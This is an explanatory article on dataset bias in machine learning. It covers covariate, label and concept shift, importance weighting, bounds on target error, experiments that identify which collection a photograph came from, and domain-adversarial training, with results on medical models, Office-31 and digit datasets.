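# Domain adaptation, semi-supervised learning and generative models as remedies for dataset bias: where they worked and where they failed

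## Dataset bias and the three kinds of remedy

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the part of the world it is meant to represent. Every dataset contains traces of how it was made, such as the camera used, the choice of patients and the labelling rules. A model can learn these traces instead of the task and then make more mistakes on data collected elsewhere. Researchers have tried to correct this with domain adaptation, with semi-supervised learning that draws on unlabelled data, and with generative models that translate or create examples.

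One example comes from the diagnosis of acute aortic dissection, a tear in the inner layer of the body's main artery. In *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection*, Eggleton, Ryan and Gallego (2026) describe a model, published by Kolossváry's group in 2023, that uses chest X-rays and clinical data to detect the tear. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, was 0.86 in internal tests and 0.67 at an external hospital. Guessing gives 0.5. Further training on the external hospital's data raised the AUROC there only to 0.74. The setting that supplied the labelled training data is called the source domain, and the external hospital, where doctors would want to use the model, is the target domain.

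Such drops are common. The review *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* reports that AUROC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 when researchers applied intensive-care models to outside patients. Likely causes include differences in populations, laboratory reference ranges, coding standards and clinical routines. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first sepsis model from Epic, a maker of hospital record software, scored between 0.47 and 0.83 in outside tests. Epic's second version, which is trained on each hospital's own records, scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. But local training needs local labels, which are the expensive part. Most adaptation research is about how well models can perform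 without them.

### Three ways for two domains to differ

Take two invented hospitals, A (source) and B (target), and a model that predicts pneumonia.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. Suppose that at hospitals A and B, 5% of patients under 65 and 20% of older patients have pneumonia. At A, 80% of patients are under 65; at B, only 30% are. The overall rate is then 8% at A and 15.5% at B, even though each age group has the same risk at both hospitals.

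Label shift changes the proportions of the labels, while each class looks the same. Suppose that at both hospitals, 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it have a white patch on the X-ray, but 10% of patients at A have pneumonia and 30% at B. A patient with a patch then has a 47% chance of having pneumonia at A and a 77% chance at B. A model that has learned A's probabilities will underestimate the chance of pneumonia at B.

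With concept shift, the same input receives a different label. Of 100 patients with identical measurements, hospital A might record sepsis in 40 and hospital B, under a stricter definition, in 15. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic trained its second model on the Sepsis-3 definition, so a hospital that defines sepsis differently will label some patients differently from the model. Unlabelled records from B cannot reveal the problem, because the measurements look the same.

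### What data each setting allows

Methods also differ in what they assume a hospital can supply, and comparing scores across these settings is a common way to get confused.

| Setting | Source data | Target data in training | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | Labelled, from several domains | None | Model stays fixed |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labelled | Unlabelled | Model stays fixed |
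| Semi-supervised domain adaptation | Labelled | Unlabelled, plus a few labels | Model stays fixed |
| Test-time adaptation | Labelled, for the original training only | None | Model keeps updating on unlabelled target data as they arrive |

### The three families

Domain adaptation methods, in the narrow sense, change how training uses the source data. They give more weight to source examples that resemble the target data, or they align source and target features, for instance through adversarial training against a network trained to tell the domains apart.

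Semi-supervised methods use the unlabelled target data for training. In self-training, a model predicts labels for target examples, called pseudo-labels, and then trains on them. This helps when most pseudo-labels are right, but it can reinforce the model's mistakes when they are not.

Generative models change the data. Image translation redraws a labelled source image in the style of the target and keeps the old label, while other generators create examples of cases that the source lacks. Both depend on the generator preserving what the label describes.

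Much of the early work was on language. John Blitzer's structural correspondence learning used words that behave alike in both domains to link the two vocabularies. Hal Daumé III proposed a simpler method for cases where some target labels are available. It gives a classifier a shared copy of every feature and a separate copy for each domain, and training determines which copies the classifier uses. Blitzer and colleagues also released a set of Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, kitchenware and other goods, which became a standard test. Reviewers praise novels and deep fryers in different words, but a classifier that correctly weighted all the positive and negative words would work for both.

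### Importance weighting

The oldest remedy in statistics for covariate shift is to count some source examples more than others. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, analysed the weight

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x),

where p(x) is how common input x is in each domain. The average source loss with these weights equals the average target loss, because p_source cancels: p_source(x) × w(x) is just p_target(x).

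The two age groups from the covariate-shift example show the effect. Suppose training must choose between two models with different error rates.

| | Under 65 | 65 and over | Average at A | Average at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients at A | 80% | 20% | | |
| Share of patients at B | 30% | 70% | | |
| Weight w | 0.375 | 3.5 | | |
| Errors of model 1 | 5% | 30% | 10% | 22.5% |
| Errors of model 2 | 12% | 15% | 12.6% | 14.1% |

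Ordinary training on A's data selects model 1. Out of 1,000 patients at A, model 1 makes 40 mistakes on younger patients and 60 on older ones. After weighting, these count as 15 and 210, giving a weighted error rate of 22.5%, which equals model 1's error rate at B. Model 2 has a lower weighted error rate, so weighted training selects it without any labels from B.

The choice matters here because neither model is good for everyone. Shimodaira showed that, with enough data, density-ratio weights are optimal when the model family cannot express the true relation. If the family can express it, equal weights are optimal and reweighting only adds noise. Even in this mild example, the 1,000 weighted patients carry about as much information as 390 unweighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw².

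Suppose 10% of B's patients are children and A treats none. For children p_source is zero, so the weight would be 0.1 divided by zero, and A has no child to apply it to. The weighted average silently leaves out a tenth of B's patients. If A had treated two children among its 1,000 patients, each would get a weight of 50, and one wrong label would move the estimated error by five percentage points. The method therefore needs every kind of target input to occur in the source. *Stratified Learning* (2021) states this condition and also warns about large weights. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work still assumes either that the weights stay below some fixed limit or that they are known exactly.

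Reweighting is harder with images. Siry, Hémadou and colleagues (2021) note in *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation* that two standard digit collections, the handwritten MNIST and the house numbers of SVHN, have no image in common, so reweighting one cannot make it match the other. Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that weights influence a deep network early in training, but that their influence then fades if the network can separate the training classes. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, there is little left to trade off between examples.

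One option is to compute the weights from a short summary of each input. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) train a network to compress the input while keeping what predicts the label, estimate the ratio in the compressed space, and then fit a weighted classifier. Their upper bound on the excess error shrinks faster with sample size n when there are fewer dimensions. It scales like n^(−β/(2β+d)), where d is the number of dimensions and β measures how smooth the functions are. With β = 1 and n = 10,000, that factor is about 0.91 for 100 dimensions and 0.27 for five (leaving out constants and logarithms). The method had the best mean accuracy on six datasets, but only among four variants the team designed for the comparison. It still requires the source to cover the target, and the compression must lose nothing relevant.

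### What limits the error on the target

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped the assumption that both domains share a labelling rule and asked how bad a source-trained classifier can be on the target. For any classifier h from a chosen class H, such as all linear classifiers, they proved that

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ d(source, target) + λ,

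plus a correction for finite samples, which shrinks as unlabelled data accumulate.

The source error is the ordinary error on source data, and labelled source examples suffice to estimate it.

The divergence d measures how differently classifiers from H can behave on the two sets of inputs. Take two classifiers and compare how often they disagree on the source with how often they disagree on the target; d is twice the largest difference that any pair can produce. Unlabelled data suffice for a rough estimate. Label every source example 0 and every target example 1, train a classifier to tell them apart, and compute 2 × (1 − the sum of its two error rates). A classifier that guesses gives 0, and one that separates the domains perfectly gives 2. With 20% errors on each side the estimate is 1.2, so half of it already adds 0.6 to the bound. (Strictly, this procedure can only underestimate d.)

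The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. If no classifier in H does well on both domains, λ is large, and a small source error does not guarantee a small target error.

The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most ½ d. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

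Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ would not need to adapt a source classifier. They judged λ negligible for the Amazon reviews and left it out. Even so, the bound was too loose to be useful as a numerical estimate of error, since the estimated distance from clothing reviews to book and DVD reviews was by itself well above one half. Its shape did track the real error curves. The bound also gave a rule for combining source data with a few target labels. In their illustration with 1,600 word features, a user with more than about 3,130 labelled target examples does better to discard the source data, however plentiful they are.

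Minimising the two measurable terms can raise λ, as Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) showed with an example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. A classifier that assigns label 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no errors on either domain, so λ is 0. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input aligns the domains. Both then fill the range from 0 to 1, and the divergence is zero. But label 1 is now in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target, so every classifier's two errors sum to 1, and a classifier with no source error has a target error of 100%.

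A milder version occurs with real images. Siry and colleagues kept the same handwritten digits in both domains and changed only how often each digit occurred, from an even 10% to between 5% and 20%. A model trained only on source labels classified 99% of target digits correctly. Adversarial alignment reduced this to 67%, because forcing the two overall distributions to match pushed some digits into the wrong class. Adaptation that makes a model worse is called negative transfer.

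Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can get round λ without further assumptions. In one of their examples, with round numbers put in, source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and their label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 elsewhere. All target inputs lie above 0.9. The available classifiers give label 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7 and so labels every target input 0. Importance weighting counts only the source examples above 0.9, which moves the cut-off to 1 and labels every target input 1. If the true target labels are 1, weighting cuts the error from 100% to zero. If they are 0, weighting raises it from zero to 100%. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are identical in both cases, so a user cannot tell from them which case holds.

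The formal proof interleaves source and target points so that no input occurs in both. The covariate-shift assumption therefore holds even in the unlucky case, where target labels would otherwise contradict source labels, but it is useless there.

### How researchers score a method

A score on the target means little without the source-only model's score as a floor and, where labels exist, a target-trained model's score as a reference for what adaptation might reach. The drop from source to target is a poor substitute, as the Dutch figures in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* show. A model from the Maasstad hospital had an AUROC of 70.9% there and 69.7% at Amsterdam UMC, a small drop, but Amsterdam's own model reached 76.5% on the same patients, nearly seven points higher. A model from another hospital, OLVG, fell further, from 74.0% at OLVG to 70.5% at Maasstad, but Maasstad's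 own model reached only 70.9% because those patients were harder to predict.

The share of the gap closed puts the references together:

(adapted − source-only) / (target-trained − source-only).

In the Dutch study, a model trained on pooled records scored 71.1% at Amsterdam UMC, 1.4 points above the Maasstad model. That closes 21% of the Maasstad model's 6.8-point gap. This percentage is only useful when the gap is wide. The OLVG model's gap at Maasstad is under half a point, which is smaller than the variation between test folds, so any percentage computed from it would be noise.

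Reported results also depend heavily on how researchers choose which model to report. Most methods have settings to tune, and scores vary between training runs. Suppose the runs of one method score between 68% and 74% at Amsterdam UMC. Oracle selection, which means picking the run that scores best on target labels, would give a reported score of 74% and close 63% of the gap. A hospital without labels has to choose a run without knowing these scores, and it might choose the 68% model, which does worse than the source-only model.

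## Twelve photo collections: measuring dataset bias in 2011, 2024 and 2026

Researchers could measure dataset bias early on in object recognition because many groups had collected photographs of the same everyday things. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, took 1,000 photographs from each of twelve such collections and trained a linear classifier to identify which collection a photograph came from. With the best of four simple image descriptions, the classifier was right for 39% of new photographs, compared with 8% for random guessing. Its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as the number of training images grew.

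Part of this was expected, because some collections concentrated on whole scenes and others on single objects, and some held professional photographs and others snapshots. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five collections. The classifier still identified the source 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and in LabelMe other objects often hid part of the car.

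### Moving a car classifier to other collections

To measure how these differences affect performance, Torralba and Efros trained a car classifier on each of six collections and tested each classifier on all six. Each training set had 500 images with cars and 2,000 without, and each test set had 50 with cars and 1,000 without. They scored the classifiers by average precision. To calculate it, rank the test images by the classifier's confidence that they contain a car. For each image that does contain one, find the percentage of images with cars among those ranked up to and including it, then average these percentages. A perfect ranking scores 100 and a random one about 5.

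| Trained on | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC | Mean of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 29.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 21.9 | 19.8 |
| LabelMe | 14.7 | 34.0 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 43.6 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL | 10.1 | 25.5 | 35.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | 57.4 | 52.3 | 42.7 | 34.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | 96.9 | 42.1 | 26.7 |
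| MSRC | 9.3 | 27.0 | 24.9 | 32.6 | 40.3 | 68.4 | 26.8 |

On average, a classifier scored 53.4 on its own collection and 27.5 on the others.

The ImageNet classifier scored 57.4 on ImageNet's own test set and averaged 34.4 on the other datasets, a drop of 40%. But the test sets differ in difficulty, so the drop alone doesn't measure the effect of training on ImageNet. On PASCAL, the ImageNet classifier scored 36.0, more than 21 points below its score on ImageNet, but PASCAL's own classifier scored only 35.2 there, so training on ImageNet instead of PASCAL did not lower the score. It did on SUN09, where the ImageNet classifier scored 11.4 and SUN09's own classifier scored 28.2.

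Differences in test difficulty cancel out when the overall averages are compared, because each collection serves as the test set equally often. The gap also remains without Caltech-101, which had a very easy test set; the two averages are then 44.6 and 24.7.

Two classifiers for recognising people are apparent exceptions. PASCAL's scored 20.7 on its own collection and averaged 27.1 on the others, while ImageNet's scored 20.7 on its own and averaged 33.9 on the others. Caltech-101 and MSRC, where people were easy to spot, raised both averages. ImageNet's classifier scored 76.7 and 61.0 on those two but averaged only 10.6 on the remaining three. Even on the easy collections, it trailed the classifiers trained on them, which scored 99.6 and 78.4.

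### Four causes, and the price of an outside example

Torralba and Efros named four likely causes. Selection bias comes from which images a collection includes, for instance street scenes or the results of a keyword search. Capture bias comes from how photographers take pictures, such as placing the object in the centre. Category or label bias, a form of concept shift, arises when people define classes differently, so that one labeller writes "painting" and another "picture". Negative set bias concerns the images without the object, which represent the rest of the world. If the negative images for a car classifier leave out things that resemble cars, the classifier never has to learn the difference.

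They tested the last cause on a task where the model had to find the car within the image. They kept each collection's cars but replaced its car-free test examples with a mixture from all six collections. Average precision fell by 16% to 20% for SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL, and rose slightly for ImageNet, whose own car-free examples were more varied. The experiment cannot show whether even the pooled examples were varied enough. For example, nearly every photograph of a boat also shows water, so a boat classifier could succeed by detecting water unless its training data include many rivers and lakes without boats.

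The same study estimated how much outside data is worth. If n car examples from PASCAL and n/α examples from LabelMe produce equally good detectors on PASCAL's test images, each LabelMe example is worth α PASCAL examples. The study estimated α at 0.26, so about four LabelMe examples are worth one from PASCAL. It also estimated that raising the score of a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL examples by about ten points would take ten times as many PASCAL examples, or roughly 50,000 from LabelMe.

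An example from another dataset was always worth less than one from the dataset being tested. The highest value was for SUN09 examples used on LabelMe, each worth 0.91 of a LabelMe example, while Caltech-101 examples were worth nothing on PASCAL. Torralba and Efros judged such datasets "better than nothing, but not by much" for real-world use.

### Separating what the collections share

A year later Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, tried to remove the bias during training. Their classifier has one set of weights w for the visual world in general and a bias vector Δᵢ for each dataset i. To classify images from dataset i it uses w + Δᵢ, and for a new dataset it uses w alone. Training minimises

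½‖w‖² + (λ/2) Σᵢ ‖Δᵢ‖² + C₁ Σ loss(w) + C₂ Σ loss(w + Δᵢ).

The last two sums run over all training images. For an image with features x and label y (+1 or −1), the loss under weights v is max(0, 1 − y v·x), which is zero when the image is on the correct side of the boundary by a large enough margin. The third term is therefore small when the shared weights classify images from every dataset well, and the fourth is small when each combined set of weights classifies its own dataset well. The constants C₁ and C₂ balance these two terms.

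The constant λ controls how far the datasets may differ. When it is very large, the bias vectors shrink to zero and the method becomes ordinary training on pooled data. Setting λ to zero removes the penalty on the bias vectors.

In SUN09, for example, cars tend to appear on highways under a wide sky. The SUN09 bias vector gave the sky region a high weight, so the shared weights w can depend more on the car itself. This split resembles Hal Daumé III's use of shared and separate copies of each feature, but the third term also makes the shared weights usable by themselves. The method needs no data from the target, so it is an early case of domain generalisation.

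When trained on four datasets, the shared weights reached an average precision of 0.709 for cars. A classifier trained on the pooled images reached 0.699, and classifiers trained separately on each dataset reached 0.743, so the shared weights closed about a fifth of the gap between pooled and separate training. On PASCAL, the shared weights reached only 0.558, compared with 0.590 for the pooled classifier.

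In the harder test, Khosla and colleagues left one dataset out of training entirely. Across five kinds of object, the shared weights improved on pooling by an average of 2.8% at saying whether an image contained the object and 0.7% at locating it. The bias vectors seemed to capture each dataset's bias. When the researchers used them to guess which dataset car and person images came from, a task they had not trained them for, a dataset's own vector identified its images best in seven of eight cases.

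The gain disappeared with better image features. In *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) replaced the hand-designed features with the internal activations of a neural network already trained on ImageNet. Khosla's method had usually beaten pooling with the old features, but pooling usually won with the new ones. They suggest that the richer features also record more of what is peculiar to each dataset, which leaves the method less shared information to find. The new features also made it easier to identify which dataset an image came from.

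The new features did not remove negative set bias either. A cow classifier trained on one collection, MSRCORID, scored 14.1 on PASCAL with PASCAL's own negatives. It scored 69.4 when the researchers kept PASCAL's cows but used negatives from MSRCORID. The classifier mainly had trouble distinguishing PASCAL's cows from PASCAL's other images.

Tommasi and colleagues also trained on noisy Bing search results and tested on two cleaner collections, Caltech-256 and SUN. Methods that selected the Bing images most similar to the target collection, or divided the Bing images into subgroups, did no better than using all of them, even when the researchers used target labels to choose the best subgroup.

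A simple form of self-training did help. It classified the target images, added the two most confidently classified images per class to the training set with their pseudo-labels, and repeated this ten times. The gain was largest when there were few source images. With the older descriptions, wrong pseudo-labels were more likely to cause errors in later rounds.

### Three web collections in 2024

By then researchers had begun to build far larger and more varied collections, but a network could still tell them apart. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming test on three of them: YFCC, with 100 million images from the photo site Flickr; CC, with 12 million images from across the internet; and DataComp, with a billion from the web archive Common Crawl. A network trained on a million images from each correctly named the source of 84.7% of new images, compared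 with 33.3% for guessing.

A network with 7,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the usual size, reached 72.4% accuracy. Twenty machine-learning researchers who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked averaged 45.4%.

Liu and He repeated the test for every trio from six large collections, and accuracy exceeded 80% in 16 of the 20 trios. The lowest was 62.8%, for a trio that included both DataComp and LAION, which come from Common Crawl and went through similar filtering. The network could even tell ImageNet's validation images from those of ImageNetV2, a later attempt to repeat the same collection procedure, with 81.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

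The network might have merely memorised its training images. To test this, Liu and He built a control from three "pseudo-datasets", all random samples of YFCC. With up to 10,000 images in each, and no random alterations to the images during training, the network learned every training label. With 100,000 it failed to learn them at all. Even when it had learned every training label, its accuracy on new images stayed at about 33%, which is chance level. With the actual datasets, more training images raised accuracy on new images.

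The control shows that the network succeeds only when the collections differ in some real way. It cannot show what kind of difference is needed, because samples of YFCC share image sizes and file formats as well as subject matter.

To rule out such technical traces, Liu and He altered the images before training and testing. Accuracy was 78.1% after heavy blurring, 75.1% after adding strong noise, and 68.4% after shrinking the images to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the network relied on more than low-level traces. They also trained a simple classifier on the network's features, and it reached 27.7% accuracy on ImageNet's thousand object classes, against 6.7% with features from a random network. The network had therefore learned something about content by learning to name the collection, but 27.7% is far below the 76.7% reached by a standard method for learning features without labels.

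### Image size or content?

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that the network mostly recognises the original size of the image. Researchers resize all images before giving them to a network, but an image enlarged from 100 pixels differs in fine detail from one reduced from 640. The three collections contain different mixtures of sizes.

Their most direct test used artificial textures with no subject. They gave 1,000 textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, to three networks trained on the real collections. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. Of 1,000 textures of 640 by 640 pixels, a size typical of CC, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC. So the networks respond to size when an image has no other cues, but this test doesn't show how much they depend on it for real photographs.

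Two further tests were meant to answer that, but neither separates the effect of image size from that of content. In the first, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every image to 112 pixels before enlarging it to the usual 224, which blurs the traces of earlier resizing. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%, but the shrinking also discards real detail. Liu and He had reduced images further, to 64 by 64 pixels, and still measured 78.4% accuracy with a hundred times as many training images.

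Second, they shrank each image, enlarged it to its original size, and kept only the difference between the restored image and the original. Networks trained on these differences reached 88–89%, slightly more than with the full images. The differences contain resizing traces, but also the edges and fine texture that shrinking removes. Edges carry information about the source. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) reported 71.0% on the same three collections from outline drawings.

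The best evidence for a difference in content also comes from Zeng and colleagues. They had a model describe each image in one sentence, then trained a text classifier on the sentences alone. It identified the collection 63.8% of the time, compared with 82.0% for a classifier trained on the full images in the same study. Paragraph-long descriptions raised the text result to 66.1%, and boxes labelled with the objects in the image gave 61.9%. When a single image generator made new pictures from the short descriptions, a classifier identified the original collection for 58.1% of them. A sentence can hardly carry traces of resizing, although a blurred original might get a vaguer description.

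Saleknia and Sabokrou proposed a different measure of content. They passed the images through DINOv2, a network that had learned general visual features without labels, and used an algorithm to sort the results into three groups without using their sources. They then paired each group with a collection, choosing the pairing that placed the most images correctly. It was right for 46.95% of images, compared with 33.3% by chance. The same procedure matched 81.8% of images in CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten kinds of object, to their true classes. A larger version of DINOv2 raised that to 96.4% but did not improve the result for the three web collections.

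But grouping can miss what distinguishes the collections, because it follows the largest differences among the images, which may not be the differences between collections. Suppose two collections each consist half of portraits and half of landscapes, but one has 90% night scenes and the other 10%. Sorting the images into two groups would probably separate portraits from landscapes and match the collections only 50% of the time. A classifier that checked for darkness would be right 90% of the time, and time of day is part of an image's content. Saleknia and Sabokrou did try up to ten groups, and agreement with the collections stayed low.

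Their own check shows that grouping can miss a difference that is present in the features. They used software to sharpen and enlarge DataComp images, then tested whether each method could tell the originals from the new versions. Grouping scored 50.0%, exactly chance, while a simple supervised classifier on the same DINOv2 features scored 76.6%. They count this in favour of grouping, since the subject matter had not changed, but nothing guarantees that grouping misses only technical differences. The supervised result fits a finding in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) that the similarity of two images in a visual encoder depends partly on file compression and camera model.

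Image size therefore probably accounts for part of the 84.7% accuracy, and content for a substantial part. The tests based on descriptions and object boxes suggest that content alone would allow about 60–65%. The gap between that and 84.7% is not a reliable estimate of the effect of size, because many images may be recognisable from either size or content, and descriptions omit much of what an image contains.

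### When a recognisable collection causes errors

These percentages don't measure how many mistakes an object recogniser would make. Zeng and colleagues reduced each image to its average colour and could still identify its collection 48.5% of the time, largely because YFCC's photographs are darker, a difference that need not affect a car classifier.

Tommasi and colleagues provide a sharper example with ETH80, a collection of objects photographed in a laboratory, including toy cars. A classifier can almost always tell its images from those in MSRCORID. When two domains are this easy to separate, Ben-David and colleagues' bound guarantees almost nothing about how well a classifier trained on one will do on the other. Yet with deep features, a car classifier trained on ETH80 scored 90.9 on MSRCORID, compared with 99.7 for one trained on MSRCORID itself. A cow classifier trained on ETH80 scored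 only 5.3 there, compared with 97.7 for the local one. The two collections are equally easy to tell apart in both cases, so that can't explain why the car classifier transferred so much better.

Dataset bias can remain even when a naming test cannot tell the collections apart. A test that uses only the photographs cannot detect concept shift, such as two groups of labellers drawing the line between "grass" and "lawn" differently.

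A technical trace can mislead a model when it correlates with the label in the training data. If most photographs of one class came from one camera, a model could learn to recognise the camera instead of the class. Chest X-ray models that recognise the hospital can fail in a similar way. The naming test does not check for this because it doesn't use the task's labels. Adversarial feature alignment uses the same kind of classifier as a training signal, so it penalises every difference the classifier can find, including harmless ones.

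Liu and He also trained a network on each of six collections to recognise when two altered views came from the same image, and measured its loss on all six. On each collection, the network trained on it had the lowest loss. On LAION, that network's loss was 1.78, compared with 1.80 for the one trained on DataComp and 2.76 for the one trained on YFCC. In this test, networks transferred well between collections that were hard to tell apart.

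A mixture of all six, with the same total number of images, had the lowest average loss, 1.87, compared with 1.91 for the best single collection. These losses measure how well a network matches views, not how often it mislabels an object. The differences were much smaller with a second training method.

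## Shop photos, webcams and digits: adversarial feature alignment

Researchers can measure dataset bias by training a classifier to identify which dataset a photograph came from. From 2014 they also used such a classifier to reduce the bias, by training networks whose features could no longer be used to tell whether an image came from the source or the target dataset. Office-31, which Kate Saenko and colleagues introduced in 2010, was one of the standard benchmarks for this approach, called adversarial feature alignment.

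Office-31 contains photographs of 31 kinds of office object, such as keyboards and mugs, in three domains: product pictures from the online shop Amazon, webcam pictures, and pictures from a digital SLR camera. The shop pictures usually show one object on a white background, while the webcam and SLR pictures show objects in ordinary rooms. The benchmark is small, with 2,817 labelled images in Amazon, its largest domain. It is usually used to test unsupervised domain adaptation.

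### Matching averages and covariances

Early methods kept the features fixed and learned a simple transformation between the domains. Saenko's group learned a linear transformation that moved images of the same class closer together, which required some labelled target images. Subspace alignment (2013) needs no labelled target images. It finds the main directions in which each domain's features vary and maps the source's directions onto the target's.

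Other methods measure the distance between the domains and reduce it during training. A popular measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In its simplest form, which Sun, Tzeng and colleagues (2019) use in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision* to decide when to stop training, it is

‖ average of φ(x) over the source − average of φ(x) over the target ‖,

where φ(x) is the network's list of features for input x.

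Source and target data can have the same average features and still differ. Suppose a feature equals 0 for half the source images and 2 for the other half, but equals 1 for every target image, so both averages are 1. Most uses of MMD therefore compare averages after a kernel function has expanded the features, in effect adding squares, products and higher terms. The average square is 2 in the source and 1 in the target, so comparing the expanded features reveals the difference.

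CORAL, which appeared in 2016, soon after the first adversarial methods, matches covariances: how much each feature varies, and how strongly the features vary together. Its original form transforms the source features,

x′ = x · C_S^(−1/2) · C_T^(1/2),

where C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of source and target, and then trains an ordinary classifier on the result. The first factor removes the source's variances and correlations, and the second puts in the target's. If a single feature has a standard deviation of 2 in the source and 1 in the target, CORAL halves the source values. A later version adds the difference between the two matrices to a network's training loss. CORAL ignores everything except covariance. For example, the feature that is always 0 or 2 has the same mean and standard deviation as a bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 1, so CORAL would leave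 it alone.

### How a domain-adversarial network trains

MMD and CORAL fix in advance which differences between the domains count. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, trained a second classifier to find the differences. Their design became known as the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), and researchers have since used it on problems as different as matching brain scanners. It has three parts:

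- a feature extractor, which turns each image into a list of numbers
- a label head, which predicts the object's class from those numbers
- a domain head, which predicts from the same numbers whether the image comes from the source or the target

Training uses one joint loss:

E = label loss − κ × domain loss.

The label loss measures errors about the class of source images. The domain loss measures errors about the domain of all images, and κ sets how much alignment counts. (The papers write λ for κ, but λ already stands for the joint error in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.)

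Training adjusts the feature extractor and the label head to lower E, and the domain head to raise it. The domain loss is subtracted in E, so the domain head raises E by lowering that loss, which means getting better at telling the domains apart. Meanwhile, the feature extractor removes the differences that the domain head relies on.

A year later Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, extended the method and its tests. One training step on images works like this:

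1. Draw 64 labelled source images and 64 unlabelled target images.
2. Compute the features of all 128.
3. Compute the label loss from the label head's predictions for the source images, and the domain loss from the domain head's predictions for all 128.
4. Work backwards through the network to find the gradients, which say how a small change in each weight would change each loss.
5. Change the label head's weights to lower the label loss, and the domain head's weights to lower the domain loss.
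6. Change the feature extractor's weights to lower the label loss and raise the domain loss.

The only unusual component is a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain head. It passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient of the domain loss by −κ on the way back. Ordinary training software, built to minimize losses, therefore updates the feature extractor to raise the domain loss. After training, users discard the domain head.

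Suppose that raising a weight by one small unit makes the features more sensitive to white backgrounds. This lowers the label loss by 0.3, because some products have whiter backgrounds than others, and the domain loss by 0.5, because a white background identifies an Amazon picture. E then changes by −0.3 + 0.5κ. If κ is below 0.6, this change is negative and training raises the weight. If κ is above 0.6, training lowers the weight, which reduces accuracy on Amazon somewhat but makes the features differ less between the domains.

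Ganin and colleagues raise κ gradually from 0 because the domain head gives a noisy signal early in training. Their formula brings κ to 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through, so the example weight would first grow and then shrink. They did not tune this schedule, and a user with no target labels can't check directly whether another schedule would work better.

DANN follows Ben-David and colleagues' bound closely. The label loss stands in for the source error, and the domain head estimates the divergence. But no term in the objective E measures the joint error.

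### Results on digits, office objects and reviews

Ganin and colleagues tested DANN on digits and traffic signs, among other things. They made MNIST-M by blending MNIST's handwritten digits into patches of colour photographs. They also made about 500,000 synthetic images of numbers from Windows fonts, choosing the positions, colours and blur to resemble SVHN's house numbers. For traffic signs, the source was 100,000 synthetic signs and the target was GTSRB, which contains real signs of 43 kinds.

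| Source → target | Source-only | DANN | Target-trained | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% | 56% |
| Synthetic numbers → SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% | 80% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% | 43% |
| Synthetic signs → GTSRB | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% | 46% |

(For MNIST-M the paper prints a share of 52.9%, which does not fit its own accuracies.)

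DANN closed the largest share of the accuracy gap when moving from synthetic numbers to SVHN, but its gain there was the smallest, at just over four points, because the synthetic images already resembled the target. Subspace alignment did far worse than DANN. It reached 56.9% on MNIST-M and fell slightly below the source-only model on SVHN, even though the researchers used target labels to choose its most important setting. DANN did not improve on the source-only accuracy of about 25% when moving from MNIST to SVHN.

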